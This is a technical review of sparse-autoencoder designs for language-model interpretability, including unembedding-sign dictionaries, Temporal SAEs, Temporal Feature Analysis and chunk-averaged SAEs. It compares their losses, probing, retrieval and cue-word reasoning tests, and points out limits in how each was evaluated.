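Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, built a dictionary from the vocabulary without training anything. They kept only the sign of each number in Gemma 3 4B's unembedding matrix, which turned each token into a string of pluses and minuses. Tokens with similar strings form clusters, and the signs that a cluster has in common define a concept. To compute a concept's activation, they subtract the average over single-token activations from the model's activation, then take the fraction of the concept's signs that match the result.

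They compared 16,000 such concepts with a Gemma Scope dictionary of 16,384 latents on sparse probing, a standard test in which a simple classifier has to sort documents using only the $k$ most useful latents. Accuracy, averaged over four datasets, was:

| $k$ | Gemma Scope | Dictionary from the unembedding matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.837 |
| 5 | 0.940 | 0.921 |
| 20 | 0.949 | 0.945 |
| 50 | 0.944 | 0.946 |

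The trained dictionary is clearly better when the classifier may use only one latent, but the advantage is gone by 50 latents. At layer 5, however, the earliest layer Nalagatla and colleagues tried, the trained dictionary stayed ahead at every $k$ from 2 to 50. They left out four of the benchmark's eight datasets and wrote their own version of the test, so the scores aren't comparable with published ones. The tasks were to identify news topics, encyclopedia categories, languages and occupations, all of which can largely be identified from a document's vocabulary. Still, a sparse autoencoder can evidently do well on these tasks with latents that track little more than words.

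## Temporal and chunk-level sparse autoencoders

A lookup table accounts for the current token's contribution to an activation, so the dictionary doesn't have to reconstruct it. Two later designs address the same problem by changing the training objective. The Temporal SAE trains part of its dictionary to respond similarly to neighboring tokens, which a latent for a single word can't do. Chunk-level sparse autoencoders encode the average activation of a whole passage instead of the activations of single tokens.

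In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) make the same complaint as Dooms and Wilhelm. They found more than fifty latents for the word "the" in one public dictionary on Neuronpedia. They attribute this to ordinary training, which treats every token as an unrelated example. The subject of a text usually lasts for many tokens, while grammar and word choice change from token to token, and the standard loss does not use that difference.

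### A dictionary in two parts

The Temporal SAE reserves the first 20% of its latents for high-level information and leaves the other 80% for low-level detail. With 16,000 latents, that makes about 3,200 high-level ones. Write $h$ for their number and $f_{0:h}$ for their activations. Two reconstruction errors enter the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_H = \lVert x_t - (W_{dec}^{0:h} f_{0:h}(x_t) + b_{dec}) \rVert_2^2 \qquad\quad \mathcal{L}_L = \lVert x_t - (W_{dec} f(x_t) + b_{dec}) \rVert_2^2$$

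The first is the error when only the high-level latents contribute, and the second is the error of the full dictionary. The loss therefore trains the high-level latents to reconstruct as much of the activation as they can by themselves, and the low-level latents to fill in the rest. Bhalla and colleagues took this nested loss from the Matryoshka SAE, which trains small dictionaries inside larger ones.

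Nesting alone doesn't keep single-word latents out of the high-level part, because a latent for a common token like "in" still reduces error far more than a latent for a topic. Bhalla and colleagues therefore add a third term that discourages single-word latents there.

### Making neighbors agree

Training loads activations in pairs, each consisting of a token and the one just before it. Let $z_t^{(i)}$ be the high-level code of the current token in pair $i$, $z_{t-1}^{(i)}$ the code of its predecessor, $s$ their cosine similarity and $N$ the number of pairs in the batch. The contrastive term is

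$$\mathcal{L}_{contr} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\frac{\exp s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)})}{\sum_{j}\exp s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)})} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\log\frac{\exp s(z_t^{(j)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)})}{\sum_{i}\exp s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)})}$$

Each fraction in the first sum can be read as the probability of picking a token's true predecessor from the $N$ predecessors in the batch, given the token's code, if predecessors with more similar codes are more likely to be picked. The second sum does the reverse, picking the current token given its predecessor's code. The full loss adds this term, with a weight of 1, to the two reconstruction errors.

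Take a batch of two pairs, "chicken recipe" from a cookbook and "guilty verdict" from a court report. The result depends on what the high-level latents respond to:

| High-level latents | Codes for "chicken", "recipe" | Codes for "guilty", "verdict" | Each sum contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for cooking, one for law | (2, 0), (4, 0) | (0, 3), (0, 3) | 0.31 |
| One for each of the four words | all at right angles | all at right angles | 0.69 |
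| One that always fires | identical | identical | 0.69 |

In the first row, the similarity is 1 within a pair and 0 across pairs, so each fraction is $e/(e+1) = 0.73$, and its negative logarithm is 0.31. In the other two rows, every similarity is the same, so the true predecessor can't be told from the false one and each fraction is one half. The denominator penalizes the last row. Without it, a high-level code that never changed would count as perfect agreement.

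The cooking latent fires twice as strongly on "recipe" as on "chicken" without penalty, because cosine similarity does not depend on vector length. The pressure is also fairly mild. Latent activations are never negative, so the similarities lie between 0 and 1, and in a large batch perfect codes lower each sum by at most 1 compared with random guessing. Bhalla and colleagues mention that another formula might suit sparse codes better and sketch a linear one.

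Any latent that persists across tokens will satisfy the term, whether or not it has to do with meaning. A latent for French text would satisfy it, as would one like the latent Gao and colleagues found in GPT-2, which fires more the earlier a token comes.

### Topic, source and part of speech

Bhalla and colleagues trained Temporal SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160m and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 20 active latents per token. They compared these with a BatchTopK dictionary and a Matryoshka SAE. They ran the models on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge, and encoded the last 20 tokens of each question. They then used simple classifiers to predict the question's subject, which question the token came from, and the token's part of speech from each token's code.

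The Temporal SAE did clearly better than both baselines on subject and source, with little or no loss on part of speech. The same held on two other text collections. Bhalla and colleagues give the accuracies only in charts, but they do give numbers for what happens to the Pythia version when one ingredient changes and the classifier may use five latents:

| Change | Subject | Source question | Part of speech |
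|---|---|---|---|
| A plain penalty on differences between neighbors replaces the contrastive term | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| The partner is a random earlier token, not the previous one | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Half of the latents are high-level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| A tenth of the latents are high-level | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

The gain in identifying a token's source question is close to what the loss trains for, since the contrastive term rewards codes that distinguish tokens of one text from tokens of another. The gain in identifying the subject is better evidence that the codes capture meaning, because the loss doesn't train them to group by subject. It pushes apart the codes of two history questions just as it does those of a history question and a physics question.

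The Temporal SAE reconstructs activations almost as well as the two baselines. It explained 94% of the variance in Pythia's activations, compared with 95% for both baselines, and 75% in Gemma's, compared with 75% and 76%. Automated interpretability scores were also about the same, but those scores favor token latents, so they wouldn't reflect the improvement Bhalla and colleagues want. On absorption, they claim fewer split latents than the Matryoshka SAE, but their table gives averages of 2.19 for the Temporal SAE and 1.96 for the Matryoshka SAE. The spread around both averages is too wide for the difference to mean much.

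The high-level part still contains token latents. Classifiers using only the high-level latents recovered about as much part-of-speech information as those using only the low-level latents, as expected if $\mathcal{L}_H$ keeps rewarding the high-level latents for reconstructing the token. One latent in the steering experiments responds to "words related to Colorado or colon", which share spelling but not subject. It is latent 2322, which is in the high-level 20% if the released dictionary follows the paper's ordering.

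Two further tests show what the smoother latents are good for. Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated texts, for example Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and the Bhagavad Gita, and plotted the most active latents. Those of the Temporal SAE switched at the joins, while the Matryoshka latents flickered from token to token and fired across all three texts. (In another such sequence some temporal latents kept firing past a join, which Bhalla and colleagues put down to the model remembering earlier text.)

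The other test was steering the model with about 30 latents. At high strengths, the Matryoshka latents often made the model repeat one token, while a Temporal SAE latent for medical case reports still produced a readable case report. A language model graded the results. Steering added one vector at every position, which suits latents whose training makes them fire at every position.

### Context first, then the token

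Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, make the same diagnosis in Bayesian terms. An ordinary sparse autoencoder's loss is a sum over tokens, which amounts to assuming that the latents at one position are independent of the latents at every other. Real activations violate this badly. Lubana and colleagues could express up to 80% of an activation's variance as a combination of the activations at the 500 positions before it. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, is unrelated to the Temporal SAE despite the name. It splits the code in two:

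$$x_t \approx D\,(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t}) \qquad\quad z_{n,t} = \sigma\big(D^\top (x_t - D\, z_{p,t})\big)$$

An attention layer computes the predictable code $z_{p,t}$ from earlier activations and uses the current activation only to select among them. An ordinary sparse encoder then encodes the remainder as the novel code $z_{n,t}$. Riggs proposed the same kind of subtraction inside the encoder for the lookup table, but this method subtracts the part predicted from the context instead of the part predicted from the token.

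That makes the method close to a mirror image of the tokenized SAE. The table supplies the token and leaves context to the sparse latents; here the attention layer supplies context and leaves the sparse latents with what the current token adds. Lubana and colleagues compared codes for Gemma-2-2B with the slowly changing and quickly changing parts of its activations, on a scale where 1 means the same structure:

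| Code | Similarity to the slow part | Similarity to the fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dictionaries | 0.35 to 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Novel code | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Predictable code | 0.75 | 0.18 |

Grouping the tokens of a story by the predictable code, which has no limit on how many entries are active, gave groups that matched events in the story. The ordinary dictionaries grouped tokens by word, putting one "and" with another, which agrees with the GPT-2 census. However, the method's sparse latents are probably more tied to tokens than those of an ordinary dictionary. Its reconstruction error was about the same as that of BatchTopK.

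Training was less reliable. On Llama models, the novel code often took over partway through training and made the predictable code useless, until Lubana and colleagues switched the novel code's activation rule from TopK to BatchTopK. At layer 26 of Llama, about four fifths of the way up, the predictable code never dominated, and they suggest that ordinary sparse autoencoders may work better that late in the network.

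### Averaging over a passage

Another way to use the persistence of topics is to average. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained a dictionary on the mean activation of each turn in a chat. *Beyond Token Scale* extends the idea to ordinary text, in passages, or chunks, of 32 to 512 tokens. For a chunk $A$ with $L_A$ tokens, the input is

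$$\mu_A = \frac{1}{L_A} \sum_{t \in A} x_t$$

The earlier invented sizes illustrate why averaging weakens token latents. Suppose a 128-token passage of legal text has a topic component of size 10 at every position, and the word "recipe" appears once with a component of size 20. At that position, the word contributes 400 to the squared length and the topic contributes 100. In the average, the topic component still has size 10, but the word's component shrinks to $20/128$, or about 0.16. Words like "the" shrink less because they recur, but they do so at about the same rate in every passage, so the bias vector can supply most of their contribution.

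The simplest version, Mean-Chunk, has to reconstruct the average it receives. Words that happen to be frequent in a passage still matter to it, so a second version changes the target. Cross-Chunk receives one chunk and has to predict the average of the neighboring chunk $B$ from the same document:

$$\mathcal{L}_{cross} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_B \rVert_2^2 + \lVert \hat{y}(\mu_B) - \mu_A \rVert_2^2\big]$$

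Here $\hat{y}$ is the dictionary's output, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over pairs of chunks. The language model processes the two chunks separately, so $B$ can't affect $\mu_A$. A word that appears only in $A$ doesn't help, while the subject usually does. Joint-Chunk combines the two targets in one dictionary.

All these dictionaries are trained on one billion tokens at layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B and have 65,536 latents, with an average of 128 active. The baselines are a BatchTopK dictionary and a Temporal SAE of the same size. This Temporal SAE differs from the design Bhalla and colleagues describe because it divides the similarities in the contrastive term by 0.1, which makes the pressure to agree much stronger.

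Mean-Chunk explains 93.8% of the variance in its passage averages, but that number is hard to compare with the others. Each average includes the chunk's first token, which has 16 times as much weight in a 32-token chunk as in a 512-token one. If that position is an outlier in Qwen, as it is in GPT-2, some of the explained variance may just reflect differences in chunk length.

### A thousand latents at random

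To find out how common meaningful latents are, the researchers sampled 1,000 latents from each dictionary. A language model read ten strongly activating contexts per latent, each from a different document, without knowing the design. A latent passed if one stable concept covered at least six of the ten and no surface rule, such as a particular word, phrase or punctuation mark, was enough to explain the pattern:

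| Dictionary | Latents judged high-level |
|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 17.2% |
| Temporal SAE | 16.8% |
| Joint-Chunk, three other settings | 29.5% to 34.4% |
| Mean-Chunk | 34.8% |

With samples of this size, the 95% intervals run from about 15% to 20% for BatchTopK and from 32% to 38% for Mean-Chunk, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

Latents that never fired count as failures because every sampled latent stays in the denominator, but there are too few of them to affect the result. Training includes AuxK to revive dead latents, and *Beyond Token Scale* reports that under 0.025% of latents, or at most 16 of the 65,536, had not fired over the last ten million tokens. By comparison, if a quarter of the BatchTopK dictionary were dead, its 17.2% would become about 23% of the live latents.

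A more serious possibility is that some latents fire so rarely that they may not have ten good contexts for the judge to read. The paper also measures how evenly activation spreads over the live latents, and BatchTopK scores less than a fifth of Cross-Chunk's 32.5%. Most of BatchTopK's activation therefore comes from the equivalent of at most one live latent in fifteen.

The 82.8% of latents that failed aren't all token latents either. A latent could fail because the judge found no pattern or because a surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, explained it, and the figure combines these cases. It is also unclear whether the judge could see which token in a context activated a token-level latent. If not, the judge might see a cooking concept in ten passages that share only the word "recipe" and no pattern in ten that share only "told".

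The Temporal SAE's 16.8% is the most surprising entry. It does no better than the design it was meant to improve, although a fifth of its latents have a separate loss term for high-level content. Bhalla and colleagues never ran a test like this one. Their probes use only the five or ten most useful latents for each question, so a dictionary with few excellent latents can still do well.

### Retrieval and backtracking

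The next test used the code of one passage to find another passage from the same document. The candidates were the correct passage and 748 chunks of the same length from other documents, and the two passages from the same document shared at most a tenth of their distinct words. Cross-Chunk ranked the correct passage in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE, the better of the two token-level designs. Random guessing would succeed 0.7% of the time.

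Cross-Chunk's lead was to be expected because it trains on almost this exact task, just as the Temporal SAE trains on nearly the same task as the source-question test. Besides a subject, neighboring passages share formatting, language and genre, which would all help match them even without common words. A less closely related test used scientific papers from arXiv. A classifier learned to use the codes to distinguish eight fields, then labeled papers from later years. Cross-Chunk again led, with 82.9%.

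The reasoning test checks whether these designs avoid the problem that Ma and colleagues found with cue words such as "wait". The researchers had a language model write 500 passages for each of five kinds of reasoning and used 400 of each kind to choose one latent for it. For each chosen latent, they set a cutoff that at most 5% of ordinary documents would exceed. They then had the remaining 100 passages of each kind rewritten in two ways, once to keep the reasoning but remove its cue words, and once to keep the cue words but remove the reasoning.

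The Mean-Chunk latent for backtracking still detected 66% of the passages without cue words. Both token-level latents detected under 5%, which is no more than the false-positive rate the cutoff allows on unrelated text.

Part of that difference comes from how the researchers built the test. The rewriting removed the words that had activated the BatchTopK and Temporal latents, but the researchers did not look for words that the Mean-Chunk latent might depend on. The passages with cues but no reasoning also had to contain the trigger words of those two token-level latents. The researchers acknowledge this bias and defend it, arguing that useful reasoning passages often lack familiar cue words.

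A combined score averages how often a latent detects the reasoning without its cues and how often it ignores the cues without the reasoning. A latent that never fires would score 50%, with 0% on the first rate and 100% on the second. Across all five kinds of reasoning, the three other settings of Joint-Chunk scored 59.2% to 64.0%, which is 9 to 14 points above that baseline. The token-level designs scored below it, with BatchTopK at 46.6% and the Temporal SAE at 25.9%, because the test includes the words that trigger their latents.

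The researchers also scored a token-level latent by its strongest activation in the document. When they instead averaged its activations over 128-token chunks and chose a new cutoff, BatchTopK's backtracking latent ignored false cues 24 percentage points more often but recognized the original passages 31 points less often. The Temporal SAE was the best design on those original passages, which still contained the cue words.

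### Without single tokens

A chunk-level code can't say which word mattered. It also can't stand in for the activation at a position, so researchers can't run the language model on its reconstructions and measure added cross-entropy. Der and colleagues put numbers on the loss, using dictionaries of 32,768 latents for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. Their normalized error uses squared lengths, and an output of all zeros would score 1:

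| Dictionary | Error on the turn's average | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Token-level | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |

The turn-averaged dictionary does worse on single tokens than no reconstruction. The token-level dictionary does poorly on averages, which it was not trained on.

Der and colleagues then gave a language model the descriptions of a turn's active latents and asked which of ten texts they came from. The model was right 95.0% of the time with token-level latents, ranked by their single strongest activation, and 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged ones. Token-level latents help here because an unusual word is the easiest way to identify a text. When the model instead judged which latents described a turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged ones in 87.9% of comparisons. For example, one reply claimed that 95 is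 the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. Its turn-averaged latents included one for wrong answers to digit puzzles, while its token-level latents were about digits and arithmetic.

The nested dictionary in the last row is meant to keep both. As in the Temporal SAE, part of it has its own target, which here is the turn's average, while the full dictionary reconstructs each token. Its error on single tokens is only slightly higher than the token-level dictionary's. But when Der and colleagues summed its activations over a turn, about 99% of the strongest latents came from the part trained on averages, and the nested dictionary won only 31.5% of the comparisons on completeness.

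### Beside the lookup table

The designs differ most in where they put token identity:

| Design | Assumption | Needed to compute the latents | Token identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenized SAE | A token adds the same vector wherever it appears | One position's activation | In the table |
| Temporal SAE | Meaning lasts longer than wording | One position's activation | In latents, ideally low-level ones |
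| Temporal Feature Analysis | Earlier activations predict much of the current one | Every activation up to this position | In the sparse novel code |
| Mean-Chunk | What matters runs through the whole passage | The whole passage | Mostly averaged out |
| Cross-Chunk | Neighboring passages share what matters | The whole passage | Mostly unrewarded |

The Temporal SAE is the easiest to use, because after training it works exactly like an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Its drawback is that training has to hold two activations in memory for every one it reconstructs. A lookup table needs the token's ID for every reconstruction. For Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers, the table would hold about 590 million numbers, nearly eight times as many as the 16,000-latent dictionary that Bhalla and colleagues trained.

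The lookup table takes extra memory, but it frees active latents that would otherwise represent the current token. A Temporal SAE with 20 active latents still uses some of them on the current token, even if those latents are in its low-level part. That may be why it reconstructs slightly worse than its baselines at the same sparsity, whereas the tokenized SAE reconstructs better. Chunk-level designs also avoid using latents on the current token, but only because they don't represent it.

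The assumption that meaning changes slowly also excludes brief contextual latents. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, fires on only three tokens. It depends on context, but in the contrastive term it looks much like a token latent, and in a 500-token average it would nearly vanish. Der and colleagues point out that concept latents commonly fire at scattered positions rather than smoothly across neighboring ones. The lookup table removes only what is constant for a token, so it preserves brief contextual latents, including those for common word pairs.

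Since the table changes only the decoder, a Temporal SAE could also have one. Its high-level latents would then gain little from learning common words, because the table would already supply most of what $\mathcal{L}_H$ rewards them for. None of these papers tests this combination or compares its design with a tokenized SAE. Bhalla and colleagues used BatchTopK and Matryoshka baselines, Lubana and colleagues used ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK, and Der and colleagues compared their dictionary only with their own token-level and nested versions. None of them used a language model that Dooms and Wilhelm used, so the published numbers can't be compared directly either. A fair comparison would use the same model for every design, include the table's row in the count of active latents, and run a cue-word test that removes the trigger words of every design, not only those of the baselines.
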